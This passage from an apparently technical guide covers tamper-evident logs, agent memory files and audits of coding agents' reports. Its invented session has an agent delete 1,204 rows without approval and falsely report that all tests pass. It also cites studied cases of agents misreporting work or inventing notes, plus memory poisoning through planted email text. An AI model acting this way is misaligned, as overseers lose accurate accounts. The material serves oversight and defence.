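h(i) = H( h(i-1) || entry(i) )
```

Here H is the hash function, the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. The table shows a chain for four entries from the invented session. The fingerprints are made up and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters.

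| i | Entry | Goes into the hash with it | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query found 1,204 duplicates | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deleted 1,204 rows, no approval requested | 7c1e | b84a |
| 3 | Test command failed to start | b84a | 19d3 |
| 4 | Final message: "all tests pass" | 19d3 | e5f0 |

The hash depends only on a record's bytes, so writing a temperature of 1 as 1.0 or reordering the fields changes the fingerprint without changing the record's meaning. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid such false alarms by storing every event in a binary format with strict rules for field order and number format.

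Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to read "approved by user 214". A checker who hashes 7c1e together with the new text gets, say, 40bb, which doesn't match the stored b84a. The intruder can replace b84a with 40bb, but then the third link fails because 19d3 was computed from b84a, and repairing the third link breaks the fourth.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier. If the intruder deletes entry 4 and its fingerprint, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain. The log no longer contains the agent's false report to the user, so the agent appears to have simply stopped after its tests failed to start.

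An intruder who edits entry 2 can also recompute h(2), h(3) and h(4) and store the new values, because the hash function is public and needs no password. This takes a computer very little time, even for a log of thousands of entries. The new chain passes every check, and only someone who had written down e5f0 beforehand would notice that the last value had changed. A chain by itself therefore protects only against accidents and careless edits. To detect a deliberate edit, the checker needs something the intruder can't reach, either a secret key or an earlier copy of a hash.

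### Keys that the machine erases

Giving the recorder a secret key seems to solve the problem, until an intruder takes over the recorder's machine and finds the key there. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the theory behind a remedy that they had proposed for audit logs in 1997 under the name forward integrity. The recorder changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one:

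```
tag(i) = MAC( K(i), entry(i) )
K(i+1) = H( K(i) ), then erase K(i)
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. An intruder who arrives after the third entry finds K(4). To change entry 2 and give it a valid tag, the intruder would need K(2), which can't be computed from K(4) because the hash function can't be reversed. The checker keeps a copy of K(1) elsewhere, derives all the later keys from it and tests every tag.

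*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that also stops an intruder from reading entries the machine wrote before the break-in. The intruder can still destroy those entries but cannot do so undetected.

Forward integrity has gaps that matter for agents. An intruder can delete the last few entries and stop the log, so that the session appears to have ended early. To detect this, the checker has to know that more entries should follow, perhaps because the harness writes one every minute. Anyone who holds K(1) can forge the entire log, so the method is unsuitable for a dispute in which the company that runs the agent is also the checker. The method also gives no protection if the intruder was there before the first entry. Harnesses are not especially hard to break into. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw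 since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. The starting key and the tagging code, like the log itself, should therefore be out of reach of the agent's tools.

### Trees instead of chains

To show that one entry belongs to a hash chain, a logger may have to hand over every entry or fingerprint between it and a value that the checker trusts. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing in pairs. For the four entries above:

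```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)    c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)
p = H(a || b)     q = H(c || d)
root = H(p || q)
```

Suppose a customer already has the root and wants to confirm that the log contains the failed test, entry 3. The company sends entry 3 with the two hashes d and p. The customer hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the root. The other three entries stay private as long as nobody can guess them. A field that can only be "approved" or "refused" needs a random value mixed in, or the customer could hash both words and see which one matches.

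Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype tested with 80 million events. Its proofs took 3 kilobytes, where a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing, a rate few companies' agents will exceed.

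A hash tree can also show that a log's earlier entries have not changed as new ones were added. If an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries and returns when it has eight, the old root is now the hash of the new tree's left half. The logger supplies one hash, covering entries 5 to 8, and the auditor checks that combining it with the old root gives the new root. A logger who had changed entry 2 and continued from there could not supply a hash that passes this check.

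Crosby and Wallach never trust the logger, whereas forward integrity assumes that it was honest until somebody took it over. Their assumption suits a case where a company is suspected of rewriting its own agent's history. But whoever submits an event must pass the logger's signed root to an auditor straight away, at least one auditor must be honest, and the auditors must compare the roots they receive in case the logger gave them different versions. Somebody must also ask for proofs, or any tampering will go unnoticed.

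### Signatures, timestamps and outside copies

With a digital signature, the recorder signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so a checker who holds only that key cannot forge them. However, the operator still holds the private key and can rewrite the log and sign it again.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of agent logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Among the existing approaches they surveyed, they found only two with any protection against undetected alteration. The ranking is useful for comparing products, but it leaves out who controls the mechanism. A signed log gets the top rank even if its operator has the key and can change any entry. An append-only log on storage run by another company ranks two levels lower, even though the operator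 can't change it.

A timestamping authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the current time. It receives only the hash, so the session's contents stay private. The signature proves that the hash, and therefore the entries it covers, existed by that time. If the harness had sent h(4) to one at 09:01, nobody could write a different version of the session a week later and pass it off as the original. But the signature doesn't prove when the deletion took place or that the entries were accurate.

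The hashes that reveal edits can also fix the order of events between two organisations that keep independent logs. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, extended tamper-evident histories across services that don't trust one another by putting a hash from one service's past into another's record. If the database operator copies the harness's latest hash into its own log, everything that hash covers must be older than the database's next entry, even if both clocks are wrong.

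The simplest way to keep an outside copy of the latest hash is to email it. A company can send it to its auditor every hour, and the auditor only has to keep the message where the company can't edit it. An intruder who rewrites the log can then change entries made since the last email without being detected, but not earlier ones. Sending hashes more often shortens that period.

| Alteration | Hash chain alone | Chain with keys erased after use | Chain with an outside copy of a hash |
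|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry and leave the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Cut off the last entries | Missed | Detected only if the checker expects more | Detected if the copy covers them |
| Edit an entry and recompute the chain | Missed | Detected for entries from before the break-in | Detected for entries the copy covers |
| Show two readers different versions | Missed | Missed if the operator holds the first key | Detected if both readers check the same copy |

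### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and their contracts may forbid logging it.

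The recorder stores the full content of an event separately, with encryption as an option, and chains a small record that contains the hash of that content. After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, it closes an "epoch" by building a Merkle tree over them. It then hashes the root of the tree, M(t), together with the value for the previous epoch:

```
R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )
```

A second program publishes the 32-byte value R(t), but none of the event's content, on a public blockchain. Many independent computers maintain this ledger, so in practice no single party can rewrite it. If the operator later publishes a conflicting value for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the conflict is evidence of misconduct.

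With encryption on, every event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. Anyone who obtains the key for an epoch can read everything in it, so this protection depends on the cooperation of whoever holds that key. An operator can destroy the epoch's key to make its content unreadable without breaking the chain, which matters if a person has a right to have data erased.

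The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, so the protection and the richer format together added only about 27 microseconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because closing an epoch includes preparing and signing the entry for the blockchain, which a production system could do in the background. These figures come from artificial workloads on one computer. In a replay of 38 events from five runs of a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

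Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds of unpublished entries to alter. Epochs of ten events would cut that to ten seconds but raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar amounts will vary. Closing epochs only by event count also works badly for short sessions. The eight events of the invented session would wait for 92 more before anything reached the blockchain, so it would be better to close the epoch when the session ends.

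The researchers tested detection by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Their chain caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event contained its hash. With the Merkle trees added, the system caught those changes too. Neither layer caught a fork, which resembles the recomputed chain above: the operator keeps two internally consistent histories from the same starting point. Only comparing the log with the published hashes revealed the forks, and it did so in all ten cases. The researchers designed the attacks themselves and didn't test signed files or a timestamping authority, so the results don't show that a blockchain works better than those.

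Structured fields made the relevant entry easier to find in a planted incident. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one. A builder could get this benefit without hashing or any other cryptography.

The paper lists six limits. The recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and entries made after a full takeover of the machine can't be trusted. A published hash can't recover content the operator has lost. The recorder doesn't capture what happens inside the model or messages that agents exchange by other routes. If the blockchain is unavailable, entries stay unprotected for longer. Finally, an operator can delay publishing hashes on purpose, so someone outside has to watch for late ones.

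### When append-only storage is enough

Many organisations need only a log that nobody involved in the session can edit. Cloud providers sell write-once storage, where files can be added but not changed or deleted until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that hash chains on such storage are enough for internal audit. Where two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, they think a timestamping authority or a public log of hashes may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They reserve the blockchain for parties who have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

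The choice of method depends mostly on who will read the log and whom that reader already trusts. A company that wants to know why its own agent deleted 1,204 rows can rely on write-once storage if entries reach it within seconds and a different team administers it. The accounts of the agent, the harness and their administrators should not be able to delete entries or shorten the retention period. A plain hash chain is still worth adding, because it takes almost no computation and reveals copying errors.

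Crosby and Wallach warn that write-once storage is secure only if it works correctly. The reader has to trust that the storage refused every deletion, whereas a hash held elsewhere lets the reader check. If a customer sues over the deleted rows and the company runs the agent, the harness and the storage, the customer has little reason to accept the company's assurance. A monthly contract with a timestamping authority, signed before the dispute, would have settled that part of the argument cheaply.

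### What a seal cannot establish

Hashes, signatures and outside copies show that an entry has not changed since the recorder sealed it. They do not show that the entry was true when it was sealed. Entry 4 in the invented chain contains the false sentence "all tests pass", and the seal would prove beyond reasonable doubt that the agent sent it. The seal would also preserve the server's timestamp of 12:00:00.300, which is 800 milliseconds wrong. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, but they promise that nobody can hide or alter an event afterwards.

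A seal also can't show that the recorder entered every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a checker can use their hashes to detect a missing epoch, but not an event that somebody suppressed before the epoch closed. Sequence numbers don't help, because an event that never reaches the recorder never receives a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which code it is executing. A checker could then confirm that nobody had switched the recording off, though an attacker might still steal the hardware's key or find a route around the gateway.

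Until such hardware is in common use, a sealed log needs to be compared with the destination systems' records, like any other log. If a script the agent started had deleted another 300 rows through a different database account, every hash would verify and every outside copy would match, but only the database's log would show the second deletion.

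## Having the machine write its own log across sessions

People can examine a sealed log after a session, but the agent starts its next session without that history unless the harness supplies it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Without a note from the last session, the agent has to work out from the files what is finished, and it may guess wrong.

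Loading the old transcripts into the model's context window would work for sessions as short as the invented example. Fifty long sessions would not fit, and the model's accuracy declines as the window fills. Most designs therefore have the model write a much shorter account for later sessions to read. The model chooses what to include and uses its own words, so the account can omit or misstate something the next session needs.

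### Progress files, task lists and version history

The November 2025 post describes Opus 4.5's attempts to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows. The agent often attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built and undocumented, so it spent much of the next session getting the application to work again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, find a good deal of working software and declare the job done.

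To address this, the engineers gave the first session a different prompt from all the others. This "initializer" creates a script to set up the environment, a file called `claude-progress.txt` to log what agents have done, and a first commit in Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project's files. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. The list for the claude.ai copy had over 200, each with its own test steps and a `passes` field set to false. Every later session makes some progress and leaves an update for the next.

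An agent that starts a session and finds 140 features still marked false is less likely to conclude that the project is finished. The Git history contains the changed files, so the agent can also compare a claim such as "added the search box" with the code. But the agent writes the commit messages and sets the `passes` field, so either can be as wrong as the progress file. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which documents a general version of this pattern, tells developers to have a feature marked complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works. Having the harness set the field from the test program's result would be safer still.

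How much a handover must contain depends partly on the model. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work prematurely near what it treated as its context limit, even with compaction, so the engineers had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent from a handover file. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so they dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with compaction. Builders who copy an older harness may therefore be including resets that their model doesn't need, though a project that outlasts a session still needs a handover.

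Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps an append-only session log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also call `getEvents` to reread a chosen stretch of the log, such as the few events before a particular action. The agent's self-written log can therefore be short, because in a later session the agent can check any doubtful sentence against the original events. A builder with a different harness could give the model a read-only tool that searches the external log.

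### Memory files in coding agents

At the start of each session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the instructions people have written in `CLAUDE.md` and the notes the model has written for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. The model is supposed to skip anything it can work out from the code.

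Each project has a folder with an index, `MEMORY.md`, and one file per memory. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the model opens the other files as needed. If the index grows past the limit, the harness saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the rest would not load in the next session.

This arrangement works better as a memory than as a log. The model can rewrite or delete any note, so a reader may not be able to tell what the notes said during an earlier session. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes. A false note can therefore outlast the only evidence against it, unless the operator keeps transcripts at least as long as the notes based on them.

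Anthropic also sells a memory tool to developers who build their own agents. Enabling the tool adds an instruction to look at the memory directory before doing anything else, with the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". In an internal Anthropic test from September 2025, automatically clearing old material from the context improved performance on search tasks by 29% over a baseline, and clearing combined with the memory tool improved it by 39%. These results don't show that the notes were accurate, because an agent can succeed at a task with notes that are partly false.

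### Writing the entries

The following procedure turns such a memory into a log that a later session, or a person, can rely on more safely.

1. **Read first.** The harness should load the latest entries itself, since a model may not open them. The prompt should also tell the model to test what it reads. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) has a sample instruction to read the handover file before resuming a task, "then check its claims against the current files and test results".
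2. **Write at checkpoints.** Good moments are after any action that changes something outside the session, before compaction, and at the end. Each entry costs a few hundred tokens of output.
3. **Add entries and never overwrite them.** The memory tool has commands to view, create, insert, replace, rename and delete. Because the developer's software executes them, it can refuse everything except viewing and creating in the log's directory. It must also return an error if the model tries to create a file that already exists, which is Anthropic's reference behaviour, though the documentation permits overwriting.
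4. **Let the harness stamp the entry.** The stamp contains the time, the session identifier and the number of the last event, none of which the model can supply reliably.
5. **Correct an error with a new entry.** The new entry names the one it corrects. When the harness loads the log, it should put the correction beside the original, or a later session may read only the original.

Anthropic's advice on the memory tool partly conflicts with the third step. Anthropic suggests a prompt that lets the model rename or delete irrelevant files, and tells developers to remove files that haven't been opened for a long time. This suits working notes, which have to stay short. A builder can meet both needs by keeping an append-only log and a separate working memory that the model may rewrite from the log. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes another way to do this, in which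 the service tracks every change to a memory, shows which agent and session it came from, and lets a developer restore an earlier version.

### A template for an entry

The invented agent should have written the entry below after removing the duplicates. The event numbers refer to the harness log, where event 3 is the count, event 5 is the deletion and event 7 is the test command.

```yaml
# Written by the harness
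entry: 61
session: s-0417
written_at: 2026-10-05T09:01:10Z
covers_events: 1-8
corrects: null

# Written by the model
done:
  - Deleted rows from customers, keeping the lowest id
    for each email address [event 5]
observed:
  - The count query returned 1,204 [event 3]
  - The database reported 1,204 rows deleted [event 5]
  - The test command failed to start [event 7]
inferred:
  - Rows with the same email address belong to the same
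    customer [assumed from event 1; not checked]
unknown:
  - Whether the tests pass after the deletion
  - Whether any deleted row was a separate customer
next:
  - Repair the test command and run it before other changes
notes: null
```

Items under "done" record actions, and items under "observed" record results that came from outside the model. The assumption about email addresses has no such result behind it. It was not visible in the false report, because "1,204 duplicates removed" presents the rows as confirmed duplicates. When the assumption is listed under "inferred", the model can see in the next session that nobody checked it.

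Models differ in how well they separate guesses from findings. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could learn from wrong answers to database questions. The notes of the older Sonnet 4.6 contained only unverified guesses, while Opus 5 recorded past answers, warnings about traps and rules it had verified. A template can't make a model verify its guesses, but it does give unverified ones a separate place, where the model will recognise them as guesses in later sessions.

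The "unknown" field is the easiest to leave empty, since nothing in a session prompts the model to fill it. The harness can help by listing every tool call that returned an error and rejecting any entry that doesn't mention them all. It can also reject any item under "done" or "observed" that has no event number. These checks take little compute, but they don't establish that an event supports the sentence that cites it, which requires comparing the two.

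### Fixed fields or free text

Fixed fields make omissions visible and let software check part of an entry. They can also protect the entry from accidental damage. According to the page for a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict format of named fields, for its feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite a list in that format.

However, rigid rules about what to record can do harm. In 杨's account of Anthropic's experiments, forcing a model to record only its failures made its memory less helpful. A builder rarely knows in advance what will matter, so the template above has a free `notes` field for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

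In *How we solved the agent memory problem*, Svale describes a compromise between the two that his company, Sanity, uses inside long sessions. Its software finds stretches of related work and reduces each to a sentence or two of narrative and a list of facts. The narrative is for a person who wants to know what happened, and the facts preserve details such as which script supplies a setting. Svale gives no measurements, but the division is sensible, because a sentence like "debugged the test command" leaves out the command that the next session needs to run.

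### One file or many

Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* experiment shows how a model can keep too many notes. Two models played the video game with a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives the results after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders, containing nearly a million characters, and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had ten files containing about 43,000 characters and had won four badges. At one point Sonnet 3.7 spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game.

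Fable 5 is a far more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter notes won the badges. Anthropic's explanation is that Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again. It could always read its money and position off the screen, but would have lost the strategies it had tried. This rule is useful for a working memory, but a log kept as evidence also needs to record what is currently visible, such as the state of a table on 5 October, because nobody can read that off the table a month later.

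*Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to the service, recommends many small files on single topics over a few large ones. For a log, one small file per entry is convenient because the software can then block changes to existing files. The log also needs an index with one line per entry, so that a later session can find the right entry without opening hundreds of files.

### Summarising old entries or keeping them

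Svale found that one round of summarising loses useful details, and that after three or four rounds the agent retains the outline of what happened but not the specifics it needs to continue. This is partly because each summary is built from the previous one. If the harness keeps every entry and builds each new summary from the originals, details still drop out, but errors don't accumulate.

Reorganising old records can also make them more useful. Anthropic had Claude turn large collections of company documents into wikis (sets of linked pages) and compared answers with and without them. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports results for documents about mergers and acquisitions. On questions that required combining several sources, Claude was right 87% of the time with its wiki and 73% when it searched the documents directly.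 *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports another test, with 25 questions, in which answers using both a wiki and search met 61% of the grading criteria, against 53% for search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain on a task where finding a single document was usually enough to answer the question, and building and maintaining it took extra computation.

A summary is therefore worth its drawbacks when a session must connect many earlier ones. For a question such as "did the tests run on 5 October?", the original entry and the event behind it are better sources.

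### The working model or a second one

The model that did the work has the session in its context and can write an entry before a crash or a compaction. However, Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own output tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient in early runs, finding real problems and then talking itself into approving the work. The engineer had to rewrite its prompt over several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable, but this was still much easier than making the working agent critical of its own output.

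A second model that writes log entries would read the transcript instead of testing the product. It uses more compute, because it has to process the session's text again, and it can make its own mistakes. Its big practical advantage is that it can write an entry for a session that has already crashed.

Anthropic's managed service has offered something similar, called "dreaming", since May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a separate job reads an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that the developer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Review seems worthwhile when later sessions can delete data or spend money based on a note.

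For most builders, it will work best to combine two methods, with the working model writing entries at checkpoints and a second model reading the transcript after the session and appending corrections. The second model should have the harness log as well as the first model's entries, or it will repeat the first model's mistakes.

### How entries go wrong

A crash can prevent the model from writing an entry. If the invented harness had crashed just after the deletion, the model might have counted the duplicates again in the next session, found none and reported that the table had never contained any. The harness can detect the gap by comparing the last event covered by an entry with the last event in its own log. It can then append a notice such as "events 5 to 8 have no entry" before the next session starts.

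Details lost in compaction are harder to spot, because the entry looks complete. A typical sign is an entry that is precise about the end of a session but vague about the beginning, with no event numbers before the compaction. Instructions can be lost too. Anthropic explains that Claude Code rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk after compaction, but an instruction given only in conversation may be lost. If a user typed "leave the business accounts alone" early in a long session, the agent might later delete those accounts and write an entry that doesn't mention the restriction. Recording the restriction in an entry before compaction preserves it.

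A reader can usually spot an invented time because it conflicts with the harness's timestamp. An entry that the harness received at 09:01 can't be right if it gives 09:30 as the time a test finished. But a plausible invention, such as 09:00:40, wouldn't conflict. The template therefore leaves times out of the model's part, and a reader who wants to know when something happened can look it up by event number.

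Text from outside is more dangerous, because somebody may have written it to deceive the agent. Suppose a support email contains the sentence "the administrator has approved all deletions", and the agent copies it into its log as a fact. The agent then finds it among its own notes in the next session, with no sign that it came from a stranger. *Claude Managed Agents* warns that an attacker could plant text in a memory this way and that later sessions would read it as trusted, and it advises making a memory read-only unless the agent needs to change it. The log entry should include an event number that leads back to the email and should record that the email made the claim. A check for missing event numbers will not catch an entry that has the number but lacks the attribution.

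### A false entry in later sessions

Suppose the invented agent used no template and its only note was "1,204 duplicates removed, all tests pass". The next day, a user asks the agent to run the same clean-up every night. In session s-0422, the agent reads the note, schedules the deletion without testing it and writes "Nightly clean-up scheduled, tested on 5 October".

Three days later a user reports that a customer's account has disappeared. In session s-0431 the agent reads both notes, rules out the clean-up because it was tested, and spends the session examining the login service. It finds nothing and writes, "Account missing, cause unknown. Clean-up ruled out." Meanwhile the nightly job keeps deleting the account of any new customer who shares an email address with an existing one.

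Three notes now support the clean-up, but two of them only repeat the first, which contradicts the one relevant observation, the error in event 7. A fourth session would still have reason to consider the clean-up well established. If the harness had required an event number for every claim about the tests, the first session could have cited only event 7, and software could have rejected the note because that event contains an error. The second session would have had only a note to cite. References should point to events in the external log, because notes can keep citing one another without adding any evidence.

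Once someone finds the error, the correction should record that the tests did not run on 5 October and list what depended on the false claim, here the nightly job and the decision to rule out the clean-up. Those are easy to find if each entry names the earlier entries it relied on. Correcting the log doesn't stop the job or restore any rows, so the correction should also include a task for the next session.

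Something close to this happened in Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* tests. Qubit reports that Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A building where players heal their creatures stands at the western entrance, but Claude recorded it as being on the eastern side. Each time Claude left the building, it proceeded as though it had crossed the mountain. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

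The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight back into the cave and reached the city in slightly under 2,000 steps. The episode shows that three failures in a row didn't lead the agent to question its note, and that the correction depended on somebody having kept the original log. It doesn't show how often such a review would succeed, because it is a single case from a game and Anthropic was testing its own product.

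False records can also spread among agents. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from different companies work towards shared goals over weeks. While organising an event in 2025, they referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist.

In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. It had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blazer and tie to deliver products. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claude went back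 to running the shop normally, so a reviewer who looked only for faults in its later work would have had no reason to question the note.

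## Checking the machine's account against the record

Claude's note about the April Fool's meeting looked like any other note, and nothing in Claude's later work showed that it was false. To find such a note, somebody has to compare the machine's account with the other records even when nobody suspects a fault. The checker looks in the records for the events behind each statement in the account, and also checks that the account mentions every important event. The procedure is the same for a self-written log and for the final report that an agent sends its user.

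### From claims to events

The checker first splits the account into claims that could each be true while the others are false. The final message of the invented session, "1,204 duplicates removed, all tests pass", contains at least four of these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted 1,204 rows | Event 5 and the database log | Supported |
| Those rows were duplicates | Event 5 shows only that each shared an email address with another row | Without evidence |
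| The tests ran | Event 7 is an error at start | Contradicted |
| The software passes its tests as it now stands | No test result exists | Without evidence |

An event supports a claim only if it concerns the same object, in the same version and under the same conditions. Checking this match is most of the difficulty, because an agent that makes a false claim has often done real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) stayed as it was. Another agent reported a service "deployed and healthy"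 based on a health check whose output showed an older version, when the new version had not started.

In the first of those sessions, the harness log recorded a successful push, and only the pull request showed that the change had not arrived. A checker who reads only the harness log will accept many false claims of this kind.

Events missing from the log need more care than events that conflict with the machine's account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a report that ended "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which started a test program. If the harness records every tool call, the absence of a test run contradicts any claim that the agent ran the tests. If a sub-agent could have run them on a machine that the log doesn't cover, the claim should be marked "without evidence".

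Checkers also have to agree on what they may infer. In one report in Yang's sample, the agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while the team's automatic checker flagged it. Either rule is defensible, but a team that switches between them can't compare its results from one month to the next.

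### From events to claims

The checker should list the consequential events before reading the machine's account, so that the account doesn't steer their attention. The list should include every action that changed something outside the session, along with errors, refusals, approvals, departures from the user's instructions and any risk the agent came across.

A list of all events would be useless for this purpose. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final report mentioned 9.4% of its actions on average. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a complete report would have been as long as the log. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is almost no help in guessing whether a session went badly.

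Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader misses by relying on agents' own reports. They ran agents on 37 coding tasks and generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while one that read only the agents' accumulated reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one task, the agent discovered that, with certain custom user models, a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its progress reports didn't convey this. Even at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the gap was 34.8 percentage points. A model wrote the questions, and some were about trivia, but the gap was still about 36 points on the questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervision.

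A mention can be too vague to count. Two human annotators estimated that the reports did mention more than half of the missing information, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention to such reports produced no detectable improvement, while adding the evidence raised the score by 19 points. A checker should count the deletion in the invented example as covered only if the account gives the rule for choosing rows, because a reader told only "cleaned up the table" would be unable to object to the deletion.

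The agents themselves, when questioned at the same points in their sessions, answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A harness can therefore prompt the agent with specific questions before a session closes, such as which commands failed and which instructions it did not follow. The answers still need checking, but they are likely to cover more than an open-ended report from the agent.

### Support and coverage in twelve sessions

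Suppose a team checks the accounts of 12 invented sessions and gets these totals.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported | 222 of 240 | 92.5% |
| Claims contradicted | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| Claims without evidence | 12 of 240 | 5% |
| Consequential events mentioned | 51 of 60 | 85% |

The support rate is 92.5% (222 of 240 claims) and the coverage rate is 85%. Dropping the 12 claims without evidence would raise the support rate to 97.4% (222 of 228) without making the accounts any better. The three marks should therefore appear separately.

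Either rate is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. An account of one true sentence has a support rate of 100% but covers almost nothing, while an account that mentions all 60 events and attaches an invented success to each has full coverage and poor support. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out, and they suggest testing any scoring method on overstated, accurate and excessively hedged reports of the same work.

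Neither rate reflects how serious an event is. Suppose eight of the nine missing events are failed searches that the agent repeated successfully, and the ninth is an email sending the customer table to an outside address. Coverage is 85%, the same as if the ninth were another failed search. The team should list the missing events next to the rate and reject an account that leaves out something like that email, whatever its scores.

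A low rate per claim can also mean a high rate per account. The 12 accounts have 20 claims each on average. If each claim independently had a 2.5% chance of being contradicted, the share of accounts with at least one contradicted claim would be

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

or about five of the twelve. If all six false claims were in one account, the other eleven would contain none. Real errors seem to cluster somewhat: of the 162 reports in which Yang's team found a false or unsupported claim, 100 had more than one.

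Most teams can't check every claim, and a clean sample proves less than it seems to. If a checker draws n claims at random and finds no false ones, the highest false-claim rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 100 claims the bound is about 3%, so a log of 10,000 claims could still contain about 300 false ones. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean claims. The formula assumes that the claims are independent, and claims from one session aren't, so 100 claims from 100 sessions are better evidence than 100 claims from five. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If one claim in a thousand is false, a sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Claims about deletions, payments and messages to outsiders are worth checking in full, with sampling for the rest.

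### How often accounts and actions diverge

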